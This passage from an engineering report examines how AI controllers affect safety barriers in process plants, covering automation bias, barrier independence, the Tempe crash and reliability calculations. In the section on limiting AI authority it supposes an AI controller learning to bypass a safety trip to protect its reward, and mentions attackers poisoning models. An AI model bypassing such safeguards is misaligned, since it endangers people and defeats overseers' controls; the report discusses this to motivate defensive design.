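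The cap is an upper limit, so a company can't assume a factor of 10 just because someone is in the control room. That factor may be reasonable if the operator has 31 minutes, a clear alarm and a single button to press. If a deviation triggers no alarm, the true factor could be close to 1, meaning almost no protection.

### What happens when people supervise automation

People who no longer take part in a task gradually lose track of it, which researchers call being out of the loop. Markussen and colleagues list several effects, including complacency, where the operator assumes everything is fine, and automation bias, where the operator assumes the system is probably right. Saghafian and colleagues describe what the human factors researcher Endsley calls the automation conundrum. The more reliable the automation, the less attention people pay to it, and the less able they are to step in when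 it fails. An operator may therefore be worse at supervising an AI controller after it has worked well for two years than at the start.

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error, according to a definition quoted in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring software. In an omission error, people miss a problem because the automated system did not detect it. In a commission error, they follow a wrong instruction from the system. An operator makes an omission error by letting the AI controller overfill the tank because no alarm has sounded, and a commission error by opening the inlet because an advisory system wrongly recommends it.

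The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues measured commission errors by 27 radiologists. Each radiologist rated 50 mammograms after seeing a suggested rating that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists chose the correct rating.

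| Experience | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The radiologists could see the mammogram itself, so they had evidence independent of the suggestion. An operator who caught an AI system's mistakes at the rates in the last column would provide a risk reduction factor of only about 1.25 to 1.8.

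These figures do not carry over directly to a control room. Rating a mammogram takes fine judgement, whereas an operator can easily see that a tank level of 9.5 m is high. The suggestions were also wrong in 30 per cent of the later cases, far more often than a company would tolerate from an AI controller. But rarer errors could make the problem worse, because the operator would have more reason to trust the system and less practice at catching its mistakes. The experiment still shows that having a person present, even one with long experience, is poor evidence that errors will be caught.

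Studies of AI support in control rooms have more encouraging results. In *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024) put 47 people in charge of a simulated formaldehyde plant. When something went wrong, some of them received AI recommendations that changed with the state of the plant. These participants reported a lower workload and had better situational awareness. Abbas and colleagues also cite a nuclear study with 32 graduate students, in which a support system reduced both errors and decision time by 25 per cent.

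Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, used a more detailed design on a simulated plant of the same kind. They divided 92 participants, mostly chemical engineering students, into four groups of 23. The first group had a basic alarm system, the second had one that filtered out less important alarms, the third had the filtered alarms and on-screen procedures, and the fourth had both of these plus AI support. This design can separate the effect of the AI from that of better alarms and procedures.

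In one scenario, the automatic pressure control on a methanol tank failed, and the participant had to adjust the nitrogen supply by hand while pumps drew methanol out. At worst, the tank could implode. In another, a reactor began to overheat amid a flood of alarms. The participant could not repair the fault and had to prevent a shutdown for the 18 minutes a colleague in the plant would need to fix the cooling. Amazu and colleagues timed how long participants took to switch to manual control, and found that some measures of this kind help predict whether a response will succeed. A plant could record these measures without attaching sensors to its operators, and might use them to see when someone needs help.

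However, these experiments did not test whether operators notice when an AI controller fails silently. In them, a fault elsewhere in the plant set off alarms, and the AI helped the participant respond. An operator supervising an AI controller may have no alarm, and the AI may be the cause of the problem. DNV (2024) noted in a presentation that there was little human factors research on AI in time-critical systems. In a more relevant experiment, participants would supervise an AI controller that worked well for many hours and then drifted without setting off an alarm, and the researchers would measure how many noticed in time.

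### Designing the system around the operator

One response to this evidence is to make the operator's job easier, as Rodica Mihai and colleagues at the Norwegian research institute NORCE argue in *A technical perspective to human oversight* (2026), an article on AI-based drilling automation. In an interview with Havtil, Mihai says that safety in autonomous drilling "cannot be reduced to individual functions or isolated technical barriers". Crews make critical decisions in real time, with incomplete measurements and well conditions that can change quickly.

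The article illustrates the difficulty with three hypothetical scenarios. In the first, an autonomous drilling system acts on uncertain data, and the driller has too little insight into its decisions to intervene in time. In the second, an AI system carries out managed pressure drilling, which uses equipment at the surface to help control the pressure in the well. The operator supervising the system cannot see enough of the basis for its decisions. In the third, a language model writes a faulty plan, and the people using it do not understand the model's limits. The scenarios show how accidents could develop, but not how likely they are.

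Mihai and colleagues want each person to receive the information their role requires. A driller needs to know what the system is doing and how uncertain it is, while a supervisor needs to know what the system cannot do. Designers also have to limit how much they show, because a crowded screen can hide the number that matters.

The most concrete proposal is Safe Mode Management, which puts the equipment into a temporary safe state before handing control to the operator. D-WIS's *Drilling Process Protection*, from a project to standardise the interfaces between drilling systems, specifies that this state should last at least a few tens of seconds, so that an operator who has lost track of the situation can catch up. Given the 27 seconds that drivers needed, this minimum seems about right for regaining attention, but diagnosing a problem deep in a well could take much longer.

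Safe Mode Management addresses the operator's lack of time, but only once it is triggered. D-WIS names two triggers: the failure of an automated control function and a lost connection to an outside application. If the AI controller keeps running and sends plausible but wrong commands, the software may detect neither. The operator would then have to notice the problem without help.

Mihai and colleagues' approach is sufficient on its own only if the display shows the AI system's mistakes, the operator is still paying attention after months without trouble, and the equipment stays safe for as long as the diagnosis takes. The display is a particular concern if the AI system supplies its contents, because a model whose predictions about the well are wrong may also give a wrong estimate of its own uncertainty. Markussen and colleagues therefore regard clear explanations from an AI system as only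 a first line of defence.

Staffing can also undermine the approach. Offshore's *ADNOC, AGR advance AI applications for drilling and well operations* describes an AI-enabled centre that supports more than 120 rigs and reportedly lets engineers oversee two to three times as many rigs effectively. If a team takes on three times as many rigs, each rig gets a third of the attention unless the AI identifies the ones in trouble. The engineers then depend on the AI to detect problems, which makes omission errors more likely.

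### Letting the machine do the noticing

Markussen and colleagues draw a different conclusion from the same research. They call for automatic detection because they expect AI to make it harder for operators to recognise when they should activate a barrier. In the longer term, they can imagine AI also activating safety functions that only people activate today.

They are right about equipment like the tank, where one independent sensor measures the danger and a person has barely a minute to respond at full inflow. Their approach is harder to apply in drilling because, as Mihai points out, not everything in a well can be measured directly. Automatic detection works only if engineers can define the dangerous condition in advance and measure it without relying on the AI controller.

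Automation changes the work left to operators. Drilling Contractor (2024) describes the "leftover principle", by which people are left with tasks that are too rare, complex or uneconomic to automate. If machines detect every danger that engineers can define, operators are left with the most unusual dangers and get less practice at handling any danger. Cayeux, Macpherson and colleagues (2023), in *Drilling Systems Automation*, argue that systems that detect and react to drilling incidents must support the driller, because even automated advice can reduce the driller's awareness of the situation.

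The two approaches are compatible if the machine detects the problem and the operator diagnoses it. Mihai asks how drilling systems could automatically detect and flag a disagreement between models from different suppliers. Such a warning can rest on weaker evidence than a trip, because the operator checks it before anything stops. At the tank, a separate program could sound an alarm whenever the level is above 9.0 m and still rising with no withdrawal scheduled. At one-twentieth of the full inflow, this would leave the operator about half an hour to find the cause. But if the program gave false warnings every day, the operator would soon learn to ignore it.

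## Keeping the barriers independent of the AI

A barrier helps only if it still works after the AI controller has failed. Adding a second device does not guarantee this, because a common-cause failure may disable both. In such a failure, one cause disables two or more components that the designers assumed would fail separately. For example, a faulty level sensor may give a wrong reading to both the AI controller and the alarm. A controller and its barrier can have many other things in common, some of which do not appear on any wiring diagram.

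### What a controller and its barrier can share

The table lists eight shared elements and an invented fault for each that lets the tank overflow despite its trip.

| Shared element | How one fault defeats both the AI controller and the trip |
|---|---|
| Sensor | The level sensor reads a metre low. The AI controller keeps filling, and the reading never reaches the trip setting. |
| Computing hardware | The AI program and the trip logic run on one computer, which overheats and freezes while the inlet is open. |
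| Software | Two computers run the same operating system, and a faulty update freezes both on the same night. |
| Power | One supply feeds the AI controller's valve and an electric shut-off valve. When it fails, both valves stay open. |
| Network | A faulty device floods the network with messages, so neither the AI controller nor the trip logic receives the current level. |
| Data | Both systems take the tank's height from one database, in which somebody has entered 12 m instead of 10 m. |
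| Design team | The same engineers train the AI controller and calculate the trip setting, and wrongly assume both times that customers always draw liquid during a delivery. |
| Maintenance | A technician calibrates both level sensors against the same faulty gauge, and both then read a metre low. |

A manual override is not an independent barrier if its software runs on the same hardware as the AI algorithm, because a hardware crash would disable both. Markussen and colleagues give this as an example of shared hardware that is easy to overlook.

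Markussen and colleagues do not count the override as independent, whatever caused the problem, even though it would probably work if the AI controller had merely encountered an unfamiliar situation. This is reasonable, since nobody knows in advance which kind of failure will occur. A button that directly cuts the supply holding the shut-off valve open works without the computer.

A shared element is less of a problem if its failure leads to a safe state. For example, a power cut closes a tank's fail-closed shut-off valve. On a floating drilling rig, however, losing a power supply shared by the AI controller and its backup would disable both, just when the crew needed the backup.

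Sharing software can also undermine a barrier even when nothing has failed. Markussen and colleagues point out that complex data flows can hide dependencies between parts of a program, which is one reason modifications often have unwanted side effects. An update to the AI controller could therefore accidentally change a monitor in the same program. Suppliers also have considerable freedom to choose processor cards and operating systems for ordinary control functions, whereas safety functions in the oil and gas industry typically use certified components. A monitor that runs on the AI controller's computer may lose the benefit of that certification.

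The design team's mistake in the table is harder to find because all the equipment works as intended. Suppose the engineers assume that customers always draw at least 0.2 m³/s. They calculate the trip setting from a net inflow of 0.3 m³/s instead of 0.5, and get 9.80 m instead of 9.70 m. When customers stop drawing water, the AI controller is in a situation it was never trained for, and the trip acts too late. In the worst case, the level would overshoot the rim by 10 cm. A second engineer who calculated the setting without seeing the first calculation might have questioned the assumption.

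AI programming tools could create the same problem. Markussen and colleagues expect AI to generate code for control systems and to help with specification and testing. If the same tool writes the software for both the AI controller and the monitor, both may contain the same mistake about how the process works, even if separate teams use the tool.

### Limiting what the AI can change

Separate equipment offers little protection if the AI controller can change the barrier's settings. If the controller raises the trip setting from 9.70 m to 10.50 m, the tank can overflow even though the trip sensor, logic solver and shut-off valve all work. The tank can also overflow if the controller bypasses the trip, or if one sensor is stuck and the controller has changed the trip logic so that the valve closes only when both sensors agree.

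Koelemij distinguishes an AI system's capability (what it can work out) from its authority (what it can change in the real world), and argues that the decisive risk comes from authority. His rule, which engineers call authority separation, is therefore that AI must not modify trip settings or shutdown logic, or bypass safety functions, however good the model is.

An AI controller can misuse such authority without hostile intent. If its reward falls whenever a trip interrupts a delivery, and the training simulator lets it bypass the trip, it may learn to do so by trial and error. A maintenance assistant based on a language model might raise the trip setting because an engineer asked it to get rid of a troublesome alarm.

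Koelemij wants companies to separate optimisation, process control, safety, engineering and external data services. Engineering is probably the easiest to forget. Even if the AI controller has no connection to the trip, an AI assistant on the workstation that engineers use to configure the trip might be able to change it.

Several physical measures can enforce the separation:

- **Separate networks:** The trip's sensors, logic solver and valve communicate over their own wires, with no route from the AI controller's network.
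- **One-way data flow:** The AI controller may receive readings from the safety system, but the link cannot carry anything back. One design has a light source at one end of an optical fibre and only a light detector at the other.
- **Physical keys:** The logic solver accepts changes only when somebody turns a key on its cabinet. This works only if people turn the key back and remove it afterwards.
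- **Write protection:** A switch on the trip sensor blocks changes to its settings. Otherwise somebody could remotely rescale the sensor to read a metre low, without touching the trip logic.

A company can also deny the AI controller's user account permission to change the trip. This is useful, but unlike a metal key, which a program cannot turn, the restriction relies on software that may contain an error or be open to attack.

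### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car controlled by Uber's automated driving system hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a modified Volvo with a factory system that could warn the driver and brake automatically for pedestrians. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the factory system switched off automatically whenever Uber's system was driving.

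The companies considered the two systems incompatible for two reasons. Their radars used the same frequencies, so each system might misinterpret the other's signals. The car's brake module also had no rule for which system's braking command should take priority.

Uber's system first detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, but never as a pedestrian, because its design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her previous positions, so it did not predict that she would walk into the car's path. It recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact.

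The software then suppressed braking for one second. Uber had programmed this delay because it worried that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. The delay gave the software time to verify the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the operator received no alert when the delay began. When it ended, the software calculated that its maximum permitted braking could not prevent the collision. By design, it then sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually instead of braking hard to reduce the force of the impact. The car was travelling at 39 mph when it hit her.

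Removing the delay alone would not have been enough. The software limited deceleration to 7 m/s² and allowed it to increase by only 5 m/s² per second. Reaching the maximum would have taken 7 / 5 = 1.4 seconds, longer than the time left when the software recognised the emergency.

Volvo later simulated the factory system's response to 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. The system started braking 1.4 seconds before the original moment of impact. It avoided the collision in 17 cases and reduced the speed at impact to less than 10 mph in the other three. These results are probably optimistic, since Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. The car was also travelling slightly faster than 43 mph, the highest speed at which the system could avoid or mitigate a collision with a pedestrian. The system might therefore have failed, but leaving it on would still have been better than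 switching it off.

Engineers at another company had designed the factory system, which had its own sensors and software. It could have braked even if nobody knew that Uber's software discarded a pedestrian's earlier positions. The NTSB concluded that turning off the factory system without fully replacing its capabilities removed a layer of safety and increased the risk of testing on public roads.

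This left the operator as the main safeguard. The NTSB concluded that the probable cause of the crash was that she was distracted by her phone, and that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe. It also criticised Uber's safety culture, including inadequate risk assessment and supervision of operators. A few months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one.

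Uber solved the technical conflicts by changing the frequency of its radars and working with Volvo on a priority rule for the brakes. When Uber resumed testing on public roads in December 2018, it left the factory system on. It also removed the one-second delay and put two people in each car again. Before the crash, Uber's head of operations had also acted as safety manager. Afterwards, Uber created a safety department and made its operational safety and training teams independent of the teams that developed and tested the driving system.

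### When one attack targets both

The faults in the earlier table happen by accident, but an attacker can look for a way to defeat the controller and the barrier together. At the tank, an intruder might make the AI controller's level display read 5 m and raise the trip setting to 12 m. These two failures would hardly ever coincide by chance, so a risk estimate that treats them as unrelated can be far too low if one intruder can reach both systems.

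AI adds new methods of attack. Markussen and colleagues describe attackers who tamper with training data or subtly change a model's inputs so that it makes a wrong decision. A properly separated trip still protects against the resulting commands, so the greater danger is that an intruder could reach the trip through the AI system.

In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies from the US and six other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology is the computers and devices that control physical equipment. The guidance warns that attackers can manipulate AI systems to bypass safety measures, and that AI may open new routes into a plant from the internet. It recommends that the plant's network push data out to the AI system without giving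 that system persistent access to the network.

This suits a model that predicts maintenance needs or advises an operator. But an AI controller has to send commands back to the plant. One-way data flow can protect the tank's trip from the controller, but it can't protect the inlet valve.

CISA also recommends a fallback to conventional automation or manual operation, and limits on AI control without a person in the loop. A person in the loop is a weak safeguard for equipment as fast as the tank, whose operator has about 70 seconds to respond. CISA is firmer on language models, which it says "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in these environments. It also advises buyers to ask whether a product works without continuous internet access and whether the operator can switch off its AI features. These questions are sensible because some industrial devices now come with AI built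 in, and the owner may not know what it connects to.

Companies also need to know which of their security measures would still help once an intruder has got in. Øien, Jaatun and Thieme developed a method for this with the Norwegian petroleum industry in *Cybersecurity Barriers and Performance Requirements* (2025). They apply the regulator's distinction between barriers and other useful measures. For example, checking a memory stick for malicious software before use is part of normal operation, while software that detects malicious code and stops it from running is a barrier. Tests of this software affect how well the barrier performs but are not barriers themselves.

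Øien and colleagues classified the requirements in two parts of IEC 62443, a series of international standards on industrial control system security. They judged that 34 of the 87 requirements in one part and 28 of the 51 in the other related to barriers. Many of the rest, such as passwords and background checks, help keep intruders out but do little against one already inside. The counts depend on expert judgement, and the researchers acknowledge that a definition alone is not enough to separate barriers from other measures.

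Øien and colleagues also point out that security standards often require a measure to exist without specifying how well it must work. Their method therefore adds performance requirements that a company can check, such as a maximum time for restoring backup copies of the control software. They count these copies as a barrier because the copies help a company regain control after an attack. But restoring software is far too slow to stop an overflow, so security barriers complement a separate trip and cannot replace it.

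### When sharing is acceptable

Complete separation is expensive because the tank needs a second sensor, a logic solver, a shut-off valve and cables, and people have to test and repair them. Each additional component can also fail and cause an unnecessary trip. Some equipment, such as the brakes of a car or the thrusters of a rig, cannot reasonably be duplicated.

Sharing data can make a system safer. For example, an alarm that warns when the AI controller's sensor and the trip sensor disagree needs both readings. The trip sensor can send its reading to a separate alarm program over a one-way link, which leaves the trip unaffected.

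Sharing the sensors themselves needs more care. Suppose the tank has three trip sensors with two-out-of-three voting, and the AI controller uses one of them to avoid the cost of a fourth. If that sensor sticks at a low reading, the AI controller overfills the tank. The trip then needs both remaining sensors to work, because the fault that caused the overfilling also removed the trip's redundancy.

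The AI controller could instead use the middle of the three readings. This may be better than giving it a single sensor of its own, because one stuck sensor would then mislead neither the AI controller nor the trip. The remaining weakness is a fault that affects all three sensors, such as a calibration error from using the same faulty gauge. A fourth sensor, calibrated separately and measuring the level in a different way, would help to expose such a fault.

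An owner who wants to share a sensor should therefore be able to show that:

- no single fault in the shared part can both cause a demand and stop the barrier from responding;
- the barrier needs no data from the AI controller, and a fault in the AI controller's wiring cannot disturb the sensor's signal to the barrier;
- an alarm reports any disagreement between sensors, and somebody repairs the fault within a set time;
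- the shared part counts as safety equipment, so nobody can recalibrate it merely to improve the AI controller's performance.

A shared actuator also needs a rule for conflicting commands. The tank avoids this problem because its two valves are in series. In a car, the simplest rule would be to apply the harder of the two braking commands, but a false alarm in either system could then cause a rear-end collision. The rule Uber and Volvo agreed on gives priority to one system or the other depending on the circumstances. Such a rule could reduce unnecessary braking, but a mistake in it could block the barrier's command, so engineers have to test the rule as part of the barrier.

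## Calculating how much risk the barriers remove

Even a fully independent trip will sometimes fail, so the tank's owner has to decide how reliable it needs to be. That depends on how often the AI controller will drive the level up to the trip, what other barriers there are, and how many overflows the owner can tolerate. Process companies commonly make this decision using layers of protection analysis (LOPA), which assigns a number to each barrier and multiplies the numbers together.

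### Layers of protection analysis

Each barrier has a probability of failure on demand (PFD), which is the average probability that it does not work when a demand occurs. The PFD is the inverse of the risk reduction factor, so an operator with a factor of 10 has a PFD of 0.1. If the barriers fail independently of each other,

harmful events per year = demands per year × PFD of barrier 1 × PFD of barrier 2 × …

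The owner compares the result with a tolerable frequency and adds or improves barriers until it is low enough.

*Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* suggests finding the demands by drawing a demand tree. The analyst writes the overflow at the top of a page and keeps asking "how?" until the answers are specific enough to have a frequency, such as a level sensor that reads low. The tree leaves out all the barriers, which makes it easier to spot causes that no barrier covers. The analyst then adds up the frequencies of the separate causes.

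The frequency of some demands depends on how often the tank is filled. With 50 deliveries a year, a controller that badly mishandles one delivery in 500 causes 0.1 demands a year. If an AI system schedules twice as many deliveries, the demands double even though the controller is no worse. The Process Safety Leadership Group warns that such changes can happen in normal operation without anyone noticing that they undermine the analysis.

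A barrier counts in the calculation only if it can prevent the harm by itself, it is independent of the other barriers and of the cause, and the company can check its performance over time. A high-level alarm is not a complete barrier, because somebody has to respond to it and have a way to stop the flow. Two barriers that share a component normally count as one. If the operator's button and the trip both close the same shut-off valve, the company cannot multiply their probabilities of failure on demand (PFDs). For the operator's response to count separately, the operator needs another way to stop the flow, such as switching off the supply pump.

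The tolerable frequency is a policy choice. For a single scenario that could kill between two and ten people, the Process Safety Leadership Group regards less than one such accident in a million years as broadly acceptable. If the frequency is between that and one in 10,000 years, the owner must have reduced the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. Suppose the tank's owner sets a target of 10⁻⁴ overflows a year, or one in 10,000 years. If one overflow in ten happens in weather calm enough for a large vapour cloud to form, and somebody is near the tank half the time, there will be at most 10⁻⁴ × 0.1 × 0.5 = 5 × 10⁻⁶ fatal accidents a year.

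These extra factors also have to be independent. If the site's procedures send operators out to look for a suspected leak, somebody will probably be near the tank whenever it overflows, and the factor of one half is wrong.

### How often will the controller fail?

The demand rate is the hardest number to find. Markussen and colleagues describe a rule in the safety standards for control functions without a safety integrity level (SIL), one of four defined grades of reliability and rigour. If such a function controls a safety-critical process, the company must assume that a dangerous undetected fault will occur more often than once in ten years.

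The Process Safety Leadership Group gives the limit as 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, which is about 0.088 a year, or one every 11 years. The limit covers the whole arrangement for normal control, including the sensor, the computer, the valve and any people who take part. A company may not claim a lower rate even if its own records look better. One reason is that companies may change ordinary control software without the strict checks that apply to a safety function. This applies at least as strongly to a learned model, because ten good years with earlier versions are little evidence of how a newly retrained version will perform.

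The rule sets a lower limit on the failure rate of one failure in ten years, but it does not estimate the actual rate for an AI controller, which could be much higher, such as one failure a month.

Engineers can estimate how often a valve fails by counting failures among many similar valves. This works poorly for software, whose faults stay hidden until the right inputs occur. According to Markussen and colleagues, there is no agreed method for calculating either the probability that serious faults are present or the probability that the inputs that expose them will occur. Suppose the tank's AI controller fails whenever customers stop drawing during a delivery. Its failure rate depends on how often customers do this, so the same program could fail weekly at one terminal and never at another.

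Even for safety functions, engineers do not calculate this probability. According to *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026), they base hardware reliability on measured random failures, but for software they use more rigorous development techniques at higher SILs. The standards then treat the remaining software failures as negligible compared with hardware failures. Markussen and colleagues acknowledge that this simplification is open to criticism, but know of no better approach. The simplification cannot be used for an AI controller developed without such rigour.

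Braband and Schäbe (2020), in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, propose treating a learned model's mistakes as random failures. A safety function at SIL 1 may have a PFD of up to 0.1, so they would allow 0.05 for the hardware and 0.05 for the AI. Half of the AI's share would cover the calculated probability of a dangerous mistake, and the other half the chance that unrepresentative samples have made that calculation too optimistic. Their example, which they call academic, sorts objects into two groups using a single measurement with a known statistical distribution, but nobody knows the distribution of everything that can happen during deliveries to a tank.

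They also consider relying on experience, which would take 3 million failure-free hours for SIL 1, or over 340 years for a single tank, and 300 million hours for SIL 4. Their practical alternative is a simpler system, here the tank's trip, that has the necessary SIL and blocks the AI's dangerous decisions.

### Recent attempts to estimate the rate

Research from 2025 takes several approaches to the problem, mostly for vehicles and aircraft. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) starts from the limits that aviation sets on the probability of adverse events. For a minor event, such as a slight increase in the crew's workload, the limit is 10⁻³ per flight hour. Engineers divide each limit among the aircraft's components, using a diagram of how component failures combine. This sets a maximum failure probability for a learned model, but someone still has to show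 that the model stays within it.

*Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (2025) describes measuring the remaining risk by testing a system on samples from a set of scenarios. The tank's owner could simulate 5,000 deliveries, or 100 years' worth at 50 a year. If the level reached the trip in 20 of them, the estimate would be 0.2 demands a year. A simulation leaves out situations that nobody foresaw, so the real rate could be much higher. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) adds that engineers need a lot of data to estimate the failure rate of a reliable component, and should state how uncertain the estimate is.

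The calculated risk can depend heavily on the assumed failure rate. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) models an automated vehicle using a single failure rate for its driving policy, which chooses its manoeuvres, and its safety monitor combined. This rate was assumed rather than measured. With a rate of 10⁻⁵, the probability of an accident within 9,100 hours exceeded 3 per cent in the worst case.

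An estimate can also change during operation. In *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance*, Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues (2025) include a learned model's failures in a network of causes and probabilities, and reassess safety when the incoming data differ from the training data. They demonstrate the method on a simulated convoy of vehicles that recognises traffic signs, so the result is early.

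The tank's owner can estimate the demand rate by counting trips. If the AI controller caused one demand a year on average, there would be only about a 5 per cent chance of three years without a trip. Such a record is therefore fair evidence that the rate is no higher than one a year, provided that the deliveries were typical and nobody retrained the model. Equally good evidence for a rate of 0.1 a year would take 30 years, so one demand a year is about the lowest rate that an owner could support with a few years of records.

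### The tank before and after the AI controller

Suppose the tank originally has a conventional controller, and a plate in the inlet pipe limits the net inflow to one-twentieth of its present maximum. The controller causes 0.1 demands a year, the lowest figure that the once-in-ten-years rule permits. A separate alarm at 9.0 m gives the operator about half an hour to switch off the supply pump, so the owner credits the operator with a PFD of 0.1, the best that a person can normally claim. The trip has to provide the rest:

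PFD(trip) = 10⁻⁴ / (0.1 × 0.1) = 10⁻².

The owner then installs an AI controller and removes the plate to allow faster deliveries. The AI controller causes one demand a year. The operator now has about 70 seconds to respond, which is too little to justify any credit, so

PFD(trip) = 10⁻⁴ / 1 = 10⁻⁴.

The trip must be 100 times as reliable as before, although the trip and the target are unchanged. The AI controller's demands on the trip account for a factor of 10, and the loss of the operator as a barrier accounts for another factor of 10. If the owner had left the plate in place, the operator would still count as a barrier and a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 10⁻³ would be enough.

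The standards group these requirements into the four SILs, of which SIL 4 is the strictest:

| SIL | PFD, low demand | Risk reduction factor | Dangerous failures per hour, high demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10 to 100 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 100 to 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 to 100,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

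The original trip is on the boundary between SIL 1 and SIL 2, but with the AI controller the requirement rises to the boundary between SIL 3 and SIL 4.

According to the Process Safety Leadership Group, an owner can claim a risk reduction factor of at most 10 for instrumented protection that does not comply with IEC 61511. That limit would apply to a safety filter or another software monitor added to close the gap, unless it complied with the standard. To claim even that much, the owner would need to give the monitor its own sensor and its own way to stop the flow.

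### Hidden failures and proof tests

A trip can fail without anyone noticing. For example, a shut-off valve that has stuck open looks normal until somebody tries to close it. Companies therefore test trips periodically to reveal hidden failures, which is called proof testing.

Let λ be the rate of hidden dangerous failures per hour and τ the number of hours between tests. Suppose that every test finds every failure and that the repair is immediate. The trip then works just after a test, and the probability that it has failed *t* hours later is

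1 − e^(−λ*t*) ≈ λ*t*,

as long as λ*t* is small. This probability rises in a straight line from zero just after one test to λτ just before the next. A demand can come at any time, so the PFD is the average, which is half the final value:

PFD ≈ λτ/2.

For a trip with λ = 10⁻⁶ per hour and yearly tests,

PFD ≈ 10⁻⁶ × 8,760 / 2 ≈ 0.0044.

This rate covers the sensor, logic solver and valve together, and corresponds to one hidden failure in 114 years. The trip meets the original requirement of 10⁻² but misses the new requirement of 10⁻⁴ by a factor of 44. To meet the new requirement by testing alone, the owner would have to test the trip every 200 hours, or about every eight days.

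The same calculation, reversed, gives the highest rate of demands the AI controller can be allowed to cause. With this trip as the only barrier, the limit is 10⁻⁴ / 0.0044 ≈ 0.023 demands a year, or one in about 44 years. Under the once-in-ten-years rule, the owner cannot claim a rate that low, however well the AI controller performs.

Multiplying demands by the PFD works only when demands are rare. The usual boundary between low-demand and high-demand operation is one demand a year. Suppose the AI controller starts using the trip to end a delivery every week. If the trip has a hidden failure, the next delivery overflows the tank, probably long before the next test. The tank then overflows about as often as the trip fails, which is 10⁻⁶ per hour × 8,760 hours = 0.0088 times a year. Multiplying 52 demands by 0.0044 would give 0.23 overflows a year, which is too high because it counts many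 overflows from one failure, when the owner would have repaired the trip after the first.

This is why the standards specify failures per hour for high-demand functions. To keep overflows to 10⁻⁴ a year with weekly demands, the trip could have at most 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour. All this assumes that a failed trip stays failed, whereas the earlier example of a trip that fails once in 100 demands assumed that each demand had an independent chance of failure.

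At one demand a year, multiplication already overstates the risk by about a third. That error is on the safe side and too small to affect the choice of barriers here.

### Why a second trip is not enough

The owner could install a second trip with its own sensor, logic solver and valve, so that either trip can stop the inflow. If the two trips failed independently, the probability that both had failed *t* hours after a test would be (λ*t*)². The average over the test interval is (λτ)²/3, or about 2.6 × 10⁻⁵, well below 10⁻⁴.

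But a common-cause failure, such as a calibration error in both sensors, disables both trips at once. Engineers write β for the share of a trip's failures that are of this kind. The PFD of the pair is then approximately

PFD ≈ βλτ/2 + ((1 − β)λτ)²/3.

With β = 5 per cent, the first term is 2.2 × 10⁻⁴ and the second is 0.2 × 10⁻⁴, which gives about 2.4 × 10⁻⁴. Duplication makes the trip 18 times as reliable but still misses the target. A third trip of the same kind would hardly help, because about nine-tenths of the remaining risk comes from the common causes, and the first term alone is more than twice the target.

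The owner could reduce β to below about 1.7 per cent, for example by using sensors that measure the level in different ways and having different people maintain them. Proving that β is that low is difficult. Hauge and Øien (2016), in *Guidance for barrier management in the petroleum industry*, refer to a separate report from the same project that estimates such shares from operating experience. They also warn that a company that manages its barriers one at a time may fail to prevent major accidents, in which several barriers typically fail together.

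The table compares some arrangements, with 10⁻⁴ overflows a year as the target.

| Controller | Operator counts? | Trip | Overflows per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | Yes | Single, yearly tests | 4.4 × 10⁻⁵ |
| AI | No | Single, yearly tests | 4.4 × 10⁻³ |
| AI | Yes (plate left in place) | Single, yearly tests | 4.4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| AI | No | Double, yearly tests | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| AI | No | Double, tests every five months | 9.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
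| AI | Yes (plate left in place) | Double, yearly tests | 2.4 × 10⁻⁵ |

Leaving the plate in place and adding a second trip is probably the best of these options, since it meets the target with some margin. However, it makes deliveries slower, and faster deliveries may have been the reason for buying the AI controller. Testing more often only just meets the target, and each full test interrupts operation.

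### When AI also plans the maintenance

Markussen and colleagues warn that companies may use AI as a reason to test equipment less often. The PFD formula can also be used to calculate the effect of doing so. If the tank's trip is tested every two years instead of every year, the PFD of a single trip (λτ/2) doubles from 0.0044 to 0.0088, and that of the double trip slightly more than doubles, to 5.3 × 10⁻⁴.

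Better monitoring can justify longer intervals only if it finds the failures that the tests would have found. Suppose that 30 per cent of the single trip's dangerous failures occur in the sensor, and that software finds all of these at once by comparing the readings with another sensor's. The other 70 per cent stay hidden until the next test. With a two-year interval, the PFD is

0.7 × 10⁻⁶ × 17,520 / 2 ≈ 0.0061,

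which is still 40 per cent worse than with yearly tests and no monitoring. The software cannot learn much about whether the valve will close from data recorded while it stands open.

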